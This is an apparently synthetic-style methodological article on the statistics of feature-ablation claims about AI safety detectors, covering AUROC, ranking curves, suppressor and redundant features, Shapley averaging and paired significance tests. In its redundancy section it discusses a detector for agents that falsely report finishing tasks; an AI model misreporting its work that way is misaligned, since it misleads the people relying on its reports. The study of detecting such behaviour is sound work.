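# Post-selection inference and the instability of feature-ablation claims about safety detectors

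## What does a feature-ablation claim about a safety detector say?

A safety detector is a classifier or score that separates unsafe inputs, outputs or models from safe ones. Developers use them to flag jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), toxic text, hallucinations (fluent output with no basis in fact or in the input) and AI agents that are about to do damage. A detector uses features, each of which assigns one number to each example. Researchers who introduce a detector usually want to explain its performance as well as report it. Their standard tool is feature ablation, which means removing features, or adding them one at a time, and measuring how performance changes. When performance changes sharply at one step, researchers tend to conclude that the feature removed or added at that step matters.

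That conclusion is statistical, and it is harder to support than it looks because researchers often use the same labelled examples to order the features, pick out the interesting step and measure its size. Post-selection inference, or selective inference, is the branch of statistics that provides tests and intervals for cases where researchers used the data to choose what to test. Whether an ablation claim needs these methods depends on details that papers often skip: what was removed and from where, in what order, by which measure and on which examples.

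### Detectors and their features

Text statistics are the features that take the least compute. The hallucination detectors in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) use the log-probability a model assigned to its own answer and counts of how often the wording occurs in training data. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which deals with instructions hidden in PDF files, adds features of fonts, layout and rendering.

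Other detectors use the language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. There are thousands of these per word, so researchers condense them. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) summarizes changes in a model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, with a few numbers such as a slope. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, is a network trained to split activations into a much larger number of rarely active parts, called SAE latents, many of which people can label with a concept.

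*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that deception detectors using latents performed about as well as detectors using raw activations. The advantage of latents is that they have names, which encourages researchers to make claims about individual features. There are also thousands of latents to choose from when searching for the most informative one.

### AUROC

Most detectors output a score, and the usual measure of a score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 hallucination-detection methods, uses it as the primary metric. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, ties counting half. With unsafe scores $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and safe scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

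$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[u_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_i=s_j]\right).$$

Suppose a detector scores three unsafe prompts at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe ones at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. AUROC is the fraction of the nine unsafe-safe pairs in which the unsafe prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. The unsafe prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all three safe prompts, for 3 points. The one at 0.6 scores higher than two, for 2 points. The one at 0.4 scores higher than one and ties with another, for 1.5 points. The total is 6.5 out of 9, an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If adding a feature changes only the last unsafe prompt's score, from 0.4 to 0.8, the total rises to 8 out of 9 and AUROC to 0.89, so a change in one prompt's score has raised AUROC by 0.17.

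An AUROC below 0.5 means the score ranks examples backwards, and reversing the score's sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Authors can declare in advance that higher scores mean unsafe (a fixed sign), or they can use whichever direction gives the higher AUROC on the labels (a favourable sign). A favourable sign can never give a result below chance, so using one is already a small form of selection.

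AUROC ignores the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm, which makes it convenient for comparing feature sets but less useful for deployment. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes jailbreak detectors with high AUROC that catch few attacks at the strict threshold used in practice. Many ablation tables instead use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe examples that the detector flags). F1 depends on the threshold, which can itself cause jumps in the score.

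### Ranking curves

Put the features in some order, build a detector on the first $k$ of them, and write $A_k$ for its AUROC. The plot of $A_k$ against $k$ is a ranking curve. The jump at step $k$ is the difference between neighbouring points,

$$J_k = A_k - A_{k-1},$$

with $A_0=0.5$, since a detector with no features can only guess. For a curve that removes features the subtraction runs the other way, so that a positive jump is a loss.

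The simplest way to order features is to score each one alone and sort once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, did this for a detector that predicts when GPT-2 small, an early language model, will name the wrong person in a simple sentence-completion task. They sorted 24,576 latents by the standardised difference between failures and successes, using 300 prompts, 61 of which were failures. The top 1, 5 and 10 latents gave AUROCs of 0.839, 0.838 and 0.837; the top 20, 50 and 100 gave 0.872, 0.920 and 0.927. A variant sorts features by their weights in a detector that uses all of them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, ranked latents in this way to predict when the speech-recognition model Whisper would transcribe words from audio that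 contains no speech.

At each step, forward selection tries adding each remaining feature and keeps the one that raises performance most. Backward elimination starts from the full set and, at each step, removes the feature whose loss lowers performance least. Both methods are greedy, meaning they never revisit a choice, and both make many comparisons. A full forward pass over 42 features fits 42 + 41 + … + 1 = 903 detectors, and each point on the resulting curve is the best of the candidates at that step.

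Leave-one-out ablation removes one feature from the full set, records the loss, and puts the feature back before removing the next, so the order of removal doesn't matter. Group removal does the same with a block of related features. *CrackedPDFs* defines the effect of a group $g$ as the F1 with all features minus the F1 without $g$. An isolated test instead trains a detector on one group alone.

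### Removing a feature from the detector or from the model

"Ablation" covers several different operations. In most of the examples above, the researcher trains a new detector without the feature, and that detector can compensate by relying more on the remaining features. Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* instead keeps the trained detector fixed and replaces the feature's value with a random one from the data. The fixed detector can't compensate, so the drop in performance measures how much that particular detector relies on the feature. Two near-duplicate features can therefore both look important under Merrick's method even when retraining makes each look dispensable.

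When the features are activations or latents, researchers can also switch one off inside the language model and watch the model's behaviour. This measures the feature's effect on the model, which can differ from its effect on the detector. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's top latent predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839 on its own. It fired on 45 prompts about "the keys", and GPT-2 small got 6.7% of them right. With the latent switched off, the model did no better, getting 4.4% right. In contrast, when Aparin and colleagues shifted the 25 top-ranked latents in the last encoder layer of the smaller Whisper model, its hallucination rate on non-speech audio fell from 72.6% to 14.1%. Researchers could not have distinguished these two cases using a ranking curve for the detector.

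### The curve in the sample and the curve in the population

A published curve describes one detector, trained and scored on a limited set of examples. Readers usually want to know about the population those examples came from. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, make the distinction exact. Let $V$ be a measure of predictive performance, such as AUROC, in the population $P_0$. Let $f_0$ be the best possible prediction function using all features, and $f_{0,s}$ the best one that ignores the group $s$. The importance of the group is

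$$\psi_{0,s}=V(f_0,P_0)-V(f_{0,s},P_0).$$

This can never be negative, because the best function is free to ignore a useless feature.

Tang and Westling (2023), in *Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms*, extend the idea to whole rankings by plotting the population loss from dropping the first $j$ features. The curve never falls as $j$ grows, and it ends at the same height whatever the order. Between the ends, there may be no single best order, because one ranking can be better than another at three features and worse at six. They also point out that a feature set selected using the data is itself random, since another sample might have produced a different set. They exclude AUROC from their inference results to simplify the mathematics, so their confidence bands do not apply directly to most detector papers.

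A curve computed from a sample has none of these guarantees. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's curve falls from 0.839 to 0.837 as latents are added, which an ideal detector's population curve could not do. The drop is tiny, but whatever caused it can also raise the curve elsewhere.

Much then depends on which examples were used to select features and which were used to test the result. Selection data are the labelled examples used to choose or order features, and confirmation data are labelled examples that played no part in any choice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked latents on the full set of 300 prompts and then cross-validated the top-$k$ detectors on the same 300, so every prompt used to score a detector had already helped select its features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used test results to choose the number of latents, which it calls "a slight leakage of test data". Aparin and colleagues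 kept their test recordings out of all training and tuning, but they interpret their ranking curve in two ways. In their results section they say it levels off at 50 to 100 latents, while in their conclusion they say 10 to 25 are enough.

### What published ablations report

*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for multi-turn attacks on AI agents. The detector uses 42 features in five groups. The paper tests each group on simulated interactions, both by using it alone and by removing it from the full set. With all five groups, the detector has an AUROC of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.81.

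| Feature group | AUROC alone | AUROC without it | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Session | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Tool | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Context | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Trajectory | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the trajectory group, which tracks escalation across turns, dominates both when used alone and when removed. It does perform best alone, but the removal results depend on the measure. Removing it causes the largest drop in attacks blocked (from 94% to 76%), but removing the prompt group lowers AUROC just as much, and removing the session group lowers F1 more. The table gives no confidence intervals. The paper's main comparison also lists the detector's F1 as 0.76, while the ablation table lists 0.81 for the full feature set, a gap as large as some of the ablation effects.

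*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) adds features cumulatively. Its detector, HERALD, measures how strongly a prompt points in a "harm direction" at each layer of a language model and summarises the resulting line in seven numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 rises from 84.7 with one feature to 86.3 with all of them, in steps of 0.2 to 0.5 points. The onset layer, where the line first crosses a threshold, is added last and raises F1 by 0.2 points, yet removing it from the full set lowers F1 by 0.9.

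Those two figures should agree, because the last step of a cumulative curve and a leave-one-out test of the last feature compare the same two sets. But the set without onset scores 86.1 in one row and 85.4 in another. The sets may differ slightly, since the table spreads seven features over six rows, but the 0.7 gap is larger than the 0.5 differences that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as statistically significant. Their claim that onset matters most relies on the larger of the two figures.

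A third common plot shows cumulative attribution, so it isn't a ranking curve in this sense. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scores each of 131,072 latents by how far the latent pushes a model towards a wrong answer and away from the right one, then plots the running total of the sorted scores. The plot has a sharp elbow, with the top 0.1% of latents holding 41.1% of the total attribution. But a running total of sorted amounts bends this way whenever the amounts are unequal, and its height doesn't measure how well a detector separates hallucinations from facts. The paper reports AUROC only for fixed sets, such as 0.93 for its top 100 latents against 0.76 for 100 random ones. This is decent evidence for the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't support any particular cutoff.

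Few published AUROC curves for safety detectors seem to have an abrupt step. Aparin and colleagues' curve flattens gradually. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), adding two features to seven others raises a detector's AUROC on jailbreaks by 0.07 to 0.24, but this is a single comparison per model, not a curve.

*A Novel Differential Feature Learning for Effective Hallucination Detection and Classification* (2025) tests a detector for false summaries using the top 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of its features. F1 is 0.71, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.71 respectively, while accuracy stays near 0.59. Precision and recall explain the drop in F1 between the 50% and 20% settings, where the detector goes from flagging about 90% of all examples to flagging about 9%. Its errors shifted from mostly false positives to mostly false negatives, and there is little sign that it lost information.

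### Four explanations of a jump

A jump may reflect real structure, meaning that the population curve rises there too. The first latent in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's ranking raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.839, which reflects a real difference in failure rates. GPT-2 small failed on 93% of the prompts about keys and on 7.5% of the others. Outside AI safety, *Phase Transitions in Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2026) plots AUROC on held-out data for two families of features. The curve for one family levels off at a definite number of features, while the curve for the other rises smoothly throughout.

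The order in which features are added is another explanation. When features overlap, the one added first gets the credit. Yu and colleagues' session group would raise AUROC by 0.36 over chance if added first, but by 0.00 if added last. An order that sounds meaningful may also be no better than an arbitrary one. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a set of 20 attention heads (components that move information between words) chosen for their relevance to safety ranked at the 47th percentile of 40 random sets of the same size.

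Sampling noise also affects a jump in AUROC, because both scores come from a finite number of examples and their difference would change with a new sample. Few ablation tables include a statistical test of each step. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) is an exception. It resamples the test data to check each block of features added to a hallucination detector, and corrects for making twelve comparisons.

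Selection makes the problem of noise worse because features that score well by chance are more likely to be kept. With six examples again, three unsafe and three safe, a feature that is pure noise can rank them in 20 equally likely patterns of unsafe and safe. One of these patterns puts all the unsafe examples on top, so the feature has a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect AUROC. With 20 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 64%. If the sign of each feature can also be chosen after seeing the results, the chance is 88%.

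## When is a jump real, and how much of it depends on the order of the features?

With unlimited labelled data, there would be no sampling noise, so no feature could look good by luck. A jump in a ranking curve could then come only from the population itself or from the order in which the researcher added the features. A simple model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) features lets us calculate both effects, and the AUROCs it gives are population values.

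### The AUROC of the best linear score

Let $x$ be the vector of a detector's features. The features have mean zero among safe examples and mean $\delta$ among unsafe examples, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes. A linear detector computes the score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the features.

Draw one unsafe and one safe example at random. The difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$, because each example contributes a variance of $w^\top\Sigma w$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

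$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The weights $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ make the fraction as large as possible. Substituting them gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \Delta^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. Sewak, Siegfried and Hothorn (2026), in *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations*, derive the same formula for medical tests that combine several biomarkers. They show that the formula also holds for non-Gaussian features if an increasing transformation of each one makes them jointly Gaussian with equal covariance in both classes.

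Two features are enough to show what produces a jump. Give each a variance of 1, let their correlation within each class be $\rho$, and call their mean differences $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Adding the second feature to the first raises $\Delta^2$ by

$$\frac{(\delta_2-\rho\,\delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The term $\rho\,\delta_1$ is the mean difference the second feature would have if that difference came only from its correlation with the first. The gain depends on how far $\delta_2$ is from that value, not on how well the second feature works alone.

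### A useless feature can cause a real jump

Suppose $X_1$ has a mean difference of 1, $X_2$ has none, and their correlation is 0.9. Alone, $X_1$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(0.707)=0.760$ and $X_2$ is at chance. Together they have $\Delta^2=1/(1-0.81)=5.26$ and an AUROC of 0.948. Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ therefore produces a real jump of 0.19 in AUROC, even though $X_2$ carries no information by itself.

This happens because the best weights are proportional to 1 and −0.9, so the detector subtracts most of $X_2$ from $X_1$. $X_2$ measures the noise in $X_1$, so subtracting it leaves a cleaner signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, where one feature is signal plus noise, the other is the same noise, and their difference is exactly the signal.

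*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that suppressors are widespread in real datasets, and gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to interpret a reading. Answer length could easily play the same role in a hallucination detector whose main feature is a summed log-probability. The sum depends on length, so including length could improve the detector even if hallucinations are no longer than correct answers.

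A feature can also be informative alone but add nothing to another feature. If $X_2$ had a mean difference of 0.9 instead of 0, it would have an AUROC of 0.738 alone but add nothing to $X_1$. A flat step in a ranking curve is therefore not evidence that the feature is uninformative. But if two features are both higher for unsafe examples and correlate negatively, adding the second always helps.

Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so they don't count a suppressor as important. They object to explanation methods that do, such as ablation. In their model, setting the suppressor's weight to zero raises the squared error, because the noise it was cancelling comes back. Shuffling its values raises the error by exactly twice as much, because the detector also subtracts the noise of an unrelated example. In the example with $X_1$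 and $X_2$, shuffling $X_2$ while keeping the detector fixed lowers AUROC from 0.948 to 0.700, which is worse than using $X_1$ alone.

The disagreement is about which claim the ablation should support. The detector does get worse without $X_2$, which is what a developer deciding whether to compute it needs to know. But a researcher who writes that unsafe prompts have unusual values of $X_2$ is wrong, however large the jump. To check the second claim, researchers can use the covariance between each feature and the detector's score, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. Wilming and colleagues show that this covariance is zero for the suppressor. Reading the weights doesn't help, because in the extreme case they are 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that these weights suggest signal and noise contribute equally.

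Interactions between features are a second source of real jumps. The textbook case is exclusive-or, where an example is unsafe if exactly one of two conditions holds. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) plots it as four clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. The two features together separate the classes well, even though neither separates them at all on its own.

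In a Gaussian version, whether a jump appears depends on the type of detector. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.9 among unsafe examples and −0.9 among safe ones. The classes have the same mean, so every linear score is at chance. However, the product $X_1X_2$ tends to be positive for unsafe examples and negative for safe ones, and has an AUROC of 0.95. A researcher using logistic regression would see a flat curve, while one using decision trees could see a large jump at the second feature. Camattari, Guastavino and colleagues (2024), in *Greedy feature selection*, point out more generally that a feature can be useful to one classifier and irrelevant to another. An ablation claim should therefore name the detector as well as the feature.

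### The same population gives different curves

Now we add a third feature, $X_3$, which is independent of the other two within each class and has a mean difference of 1.2. Its AUROC alone is 0.802, the highest of the three. Because it is independent, it adds $1.2^2=1.44$ to $\Delta^2$ in any combination.

Forward selection starts with $X_3$. At the second step, adding $X_1$ raises AUROC to 0.865, while adding $X_2$ leaves it at 0.802, so it picks $X_1$ and adds $X_2$ last. Backward elimination starts with all three features. Dropping $X_3$ leaves an AUROC of 0.948, dropping $X_2$ leaves 0.865 and dropping $X_1$ leaves 0.802, so it drops $X_3$ first and then $X_2$.

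| Features in the detector | Forward selection | AUROC | Backward elimination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $X_3$ | 0.802 | $X_1$ | 0.760 |
| 2 | $X_3, X_1$ | 0.865 | $X_1, X_2$ | 0.948 |
| 3 | $X_3, X_1, X_2$ | 0.966 | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.966 |

A paper using forward selection would report that $X_3$ accounts for most of the performance and that adding $X_2$ late produces a jump of 0.10. A paper using backward elimination would report that $X_3$ is nearly dispensable, since removing it lowers performance by only 0.02, and that performance collapses when $X_2$ is removed. Both would describe the same population, without any sampling error. Each step is a correct statement about one feature given a particular set of others, and the mistake is to report it without mentioning that set.

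Guyon and Elisseeff give a similar three-feature example. The best single feature is $X_3$ but the best pair is $X_1$ and $X_2$, so no ordering of the features can give the best set at both sizes. Forward selection starts with $X_3$ and misses the best pair, while backward elimination discards $X_3$, which is a problem for anyone who can use only one feature.

Forward selection fails here because once it has chosen $X_3$, it only considers pairs that include $X_3$, so it never evaluates $X_1$ and $X_2$ as a pair. Sorting the features once by their individual AUROC gives the same order in this example and can do much worse in larger problems. Among the 24,576 latents that Moghadasi and Ghaderi sorted, a suppressor would have ranked among the thousands that don't differ between failures and successes, far below any top 100.

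Trying every combination of features would solve the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 42 features there are 861 pairs and about 1.5 billion sets of ten, and with 24,576 latents there are about 302 million pairs. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, note that choosing the best subset for a linear prediction is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that always finds it.

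### What greedy search guarantees

Das and Kempe use submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns, to explain why greedy search often works well in practice. A measure of performance is submodular if adding a feature to a set never helps more than adding it to any subset of that set. The suppressor breaks this rule because $X_2$ adds nothing to the empty set but adds 0.19 to a detector that already has $X_1$.

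Das and Kempe measure how badly a problem breaks the rule. For a performance measure $f$, a starting set $L$ and a set $S$ of new features, they compare the sum of the separate gains with the joint gain:

$$\gamma=\min_{L,S}\;\frac{\sum_{x\in S}\left[f(L\cup\{x\})-f(L)\right]}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}.$$

The minimum runs over subsets $L$ of the greedy choice and over sets $S$ of at most $k$ features outside $L$. They prove that forward selection of $k$ features reaches at least a fraction $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a linear prediction explains. If returns diminish throughout, $\gamma$ is at least 1, so the fraction is at least 63%.

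The three-feature example shows how loose the bound can be. If half the examples are unsafe and the labels are coded as numbers, $R^2=\Delta^2/(4+\Delta^2)$. The worst violation comes from adding $X_1$ and $X_2$ to $X_3$. Separately they add 0.114 and 0 to $R^2$, and together they add 0.362, so $\gamma=0.32$. The theorem guarantees that forward selection achieves at least 27% of the best pair's $R^2$. In this example it achieves 67%, with an $R^2$ of 0.379 compared with 0.568 for the best pair.

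This guarantee bounds the predictive performance of the chosen set but doesn't imply that the set contains the right features, so it offers little support for a claim about a particular feature. Das and Kempe explicitly separate their problem from that of recovering the true features. The guarantee also doesn't cover AUROC, the measure that most detector papers plot. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) extends the approach from $R^2$ to likelihood functions that satisfy a curvature condition, so it applies to detectors based on logistic regression, but likelihood is still a different measure from AUROC.

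### Averaging over orders

If credit depends on the order, one remedy is to average over all orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For each order, record how much AUROC rises when the feature joins the ones before it, then take the mean. With $p$ features and $v(S)$ as the AUROC of the best detector using the set $S$, feature $j$ receives

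$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right].$$

The credits add up to the full detector's AUROC minus 0.5. Three features have only six orders, so the averages are easy to compute.

| Feature | Credit in forward selection | Credit in backward elimination | Average over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| $X_2$ | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
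| $X_3$ | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The averages no longer depend on an arbitrary choice, which makes them clearly better than either greedy column. But they don't show the fact a reader most needs, that $X_2$ is useless without $X_1$. $X_2$ adds 0 in three of the orders, 0.10 in two and 0.19 in one, and its average of 0.06 matches none of them. Wilming and colleagues' objection also still applies, since a feature with no relation to the label has received positive credit.

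Computing exact Shapley values for 42 features is impractical because it requires a detector for every subset, about 4.4 trillion in all. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of orders. A hundred orders take 4,200 fits, less than five times the 903 fits of one full forward-selection pass. Grouping the features makes the exact calculation feasible. Yu and colleagues' fraud-inspired detector has five groups, which form 31 non-empty combinations. Their ablation already covers 11 of these, so training 20 more detectors would have given every group's average contribution over all 120 orders.

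Random orders are also useful without averaging credit across them, because they provide a baseline for the ranking curve. In the three-feature example, the average AUROC of a random set is 0.687 with one feature, 0.872 with two and 0.966 with three. Forward selection reaches 0.802 with one feature, well above the average, but its 0.865 with two is slightly below the average of all possible pairs. Plotting a few dozen random-order curves behind the ranked one would show where the ranking helps and whether a jump is specific to that ranking or appears in almost any order.

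### Redundant features

Suppressors make a feature look more useful alongside other features than it does alone. Redundancy has the opposite effect, and it is probably the more common problem with text statistics and activations, where many features measure nearly the same thing.

Two features that each have a mean difference of 1 and correlate at 0.99 have an AUROC of 0.760 individually and 0.761 together. In leave-one-out ablation with retraining, removing either one lowers the AUROC by less than 0.001, because the other carries nearly the same information. Removing both lowers it by 0.26. A reader who saw only the single removals might conclude that both features could be dropped.

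The same effect can cause a sudden drop in a removal curve. If a detector has five such near-copies and nothing else, the first four removals lower AUROC from 0.761 to 0.760, and the fifth lowers it to 0.5. The drop is real, but it comes from losing the whole group. It appears only when the last feature is removed, and tiny differences decide which feature that is, so a different one could easily be last in a new sample.

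Two features can be highly correlated without being redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish features that are perfectly correlated within each class, where the second adds nothing, from features that only appear redundant. In one of their examples, two features separate the classes equally well but have independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise and increases the separation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which raises AUROC from 0.921 to 0.977. The suppressor pair had a correlation of 0.9 and was highly complementary. Researchers therefore need to remove features jointly to test for redundancy, because a correlation matrix alone isn't enough to identify it.

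This affects a published claim about a detector of false success, where an AI agent reports that it has completed a task but hasn't. The detector, from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), uses weighted counts of words and short phrases in customer-service transcripts. When Advani removed the 30 features with the highest importance in the trained detector and retrained it, AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.939.

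The test was meant to rule out circularity. Advani had labelled false successes by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", so a detector that had merely learned those phrases would be reproducing the labelling rule. Because AUROC barely moved, Advani concludes that the signal doesn't depend on a small set of trigger words.

That is true in the sense that the detector can do without those 30 features, but it may still need the information in them. The list includes "has been", "been processed", "been confirmed", "been cancelled" and several similar phrases. The single words "has" and "been" are not on it, so they presumably remained available to the retrained detector, along with any rarer variants. Either near-copies or a widely spread signal would produce a flat result. The importance scores don't settle the matter, because the top 30 features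 hold 22% of the total importance according to the text, but their individual shares in the table add up to about 50%.

Advani's other controls are more convincing because they remove related features together. Training on the transcript without its closing message, where all the labelling phrases had to appear, gives an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.932 for the full transcript. Earlier messages may contain similar phrases, so this control may not remove every copy. A separate experiment on coding agents avoids this problem because its labels come from a database field and its features are the agent's calls to other software. Its AUROC on unseen tasks is 0.953.

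### When the jump is in the right place

A sudden change in a greedy curve isn't necessarily misleading. *Neural Greedy Pursuit for Feature Selection* (Das, Javid and colleagues, 2022) tested forward selection on synthetic data for which the relevant features were known. Its version uses neural networks as predictors and scores each candidate feature by validation error.

Three of their datasets come from physical laws. For Ohm's law, the network had to predict a current from ten features, of which only the voltage and the resistance were relevant. Planck's law also had two relevant features, and the law of gravitation had three. In all three cases, the error changed suddenly at around the number of relevant features. In a harder test with 500 mutually correlated features, of which five determined the outcome, the error also changed sharply at five.

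The experiment shows that greedy search can find a real boundary under favourable conditions, even among correlated features. The method reliably found all the relevant features only when the number of examples exceeded a threshold. The result also depended heavily on how large a change in error the researchers required before adding another feature. A lenient setting kept every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones, while a strict setting excluded irrelevant features but missed some relevant ones.

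More importantly, five features determined the outcome in these datasets and the other 495 had no effect, so there was a boundary to find. Advani's detector looks very different, with 1,859 features of non-zero importance and about 910 needed to reach 90% of the total importance. Das and colleagues also tested their method on real Boston house-price data, adding 100 random features to the original 13. One version left out 45% of the original features, and 12% of the features it selected were random. Some of the omitted originals may have been weak or redundant, in which case there was no true number of features for a jump to mark.

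## How large a jump can chance and selection produce?

Real detector papers use a few dozen or a few hundred labelled examples, so their AUROCs have sampling error, unlike the population values in the last section. A feature can therefore produce a jump even if it carries no information, alone or in combination. The possible size of the jump depends on the number of examples in each class and on how many features, steps and settings the researcher tried before choosing which result to report.

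### The standard error of one AUROC

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the population value. The usual formula for AUROC comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, who wrote it for radiologists. With a true AUROC of $\theta$, $m$ unsafe examples and $n$ safe ones,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(m-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{mn}}.$$

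$Q_1$ is the probability that two random unsafe examples both score higher than a random safe one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than two random safe ones. The formula includes them because the pairs used to compute an AUROC overlap. Fifty unsafe and fifty safe examples make 2,500 pairs, but each example appears in 50 of them, so one odd prompt affects 50 comparisons.

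The values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution makes little difference to the standard error, so they suggest the simple values for exponential distributions, $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$.

For an AUROC of 0.75 with 50 examples per class, $Q_1=0.600$ and $Q_2=0.643$. The numerator of the variance is 0.1875 + 1.8375 + 3.9375 = 5.9625. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.049, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many examples.

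Differences between detectors are harder to estimate precisely. Hanley and McNeil calculate that to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.900, each detector needs 176 examples of each class, if the two detectors score separate sets of examples.

### Two neighbouring points share their examples

The detectors on a ranking curve normally score the same examples, which helps. If the sample happens to contain an unusually easy set of jailbreaks, both AUROCs come out too high and their difference is largely unaffected. With a correlation of $r$ between the two errors, the standard error of the jump is

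$$\text{SE}(J)=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

Suppose two detectors have AUROCs near 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.049, and the two estimates have correlation $r$. If $r=0$, the jump from one to the other has a standard error of 0.069, so an observed jump of 0.05 is unremarkable. If $r=0.9$, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the same jump is 2.3 standard errors from zero. Error bars around the points of a curve don't show $r$, so readers can't tell from overlapping bars whether a jump is noise.

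Hanley and McNeil's sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), estimates the correlation using a table based on Gaussian scores. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, removed the need for a Gaussian assumption, and theirs is now the standard test. For each unsafe example, compute the share of safe examples that it outscores, first with one detector and then with the other, and call the change $a_i$. For each safe example, compute the share of unsafe examples that outscore it, and call the change $b_j$. If $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the sample variances of these changes, then

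$$\text{SE}(J)=\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{m}+\frac{s_b^2}{n}}.$$

The test divides the jump by this standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

In the six-prompt example from the first section, a new feature changed the score of one unsafe prompt and raised AUROC by 0.17. The changes are 0, 0 and 0.5 for the unsafe prompts and 0.33, 0.17 and 0 for the safe ones, which gives a standard error of 0.19. Six prompts are too few for the normal approximation, but the increase is smaller than its standard error.

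### When the paired test goes wrong

DeLong's test treats both detectors as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that both models must be fully trained before they are scored on a common sample drawn independently of the training data. Many ranking curves violate this condition because the detectors are trained and scored on the same examples.

Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, warn against using DeLong's test for nested models, where one model has all the features of the other plus a new one. Neighbouring points on a ranking curve are nested in this sense. Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, worked out why the test fails. They simulated 250 or 500 patients, fitted logistic regressions with and without a second marker,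 and compared the two AUROCs on the same patients. When the second marker was useless, DeLong's test at the 5% level typically raised a false alarm in about 1 in 5,000 simulations, rather than the expected 1 in 20.

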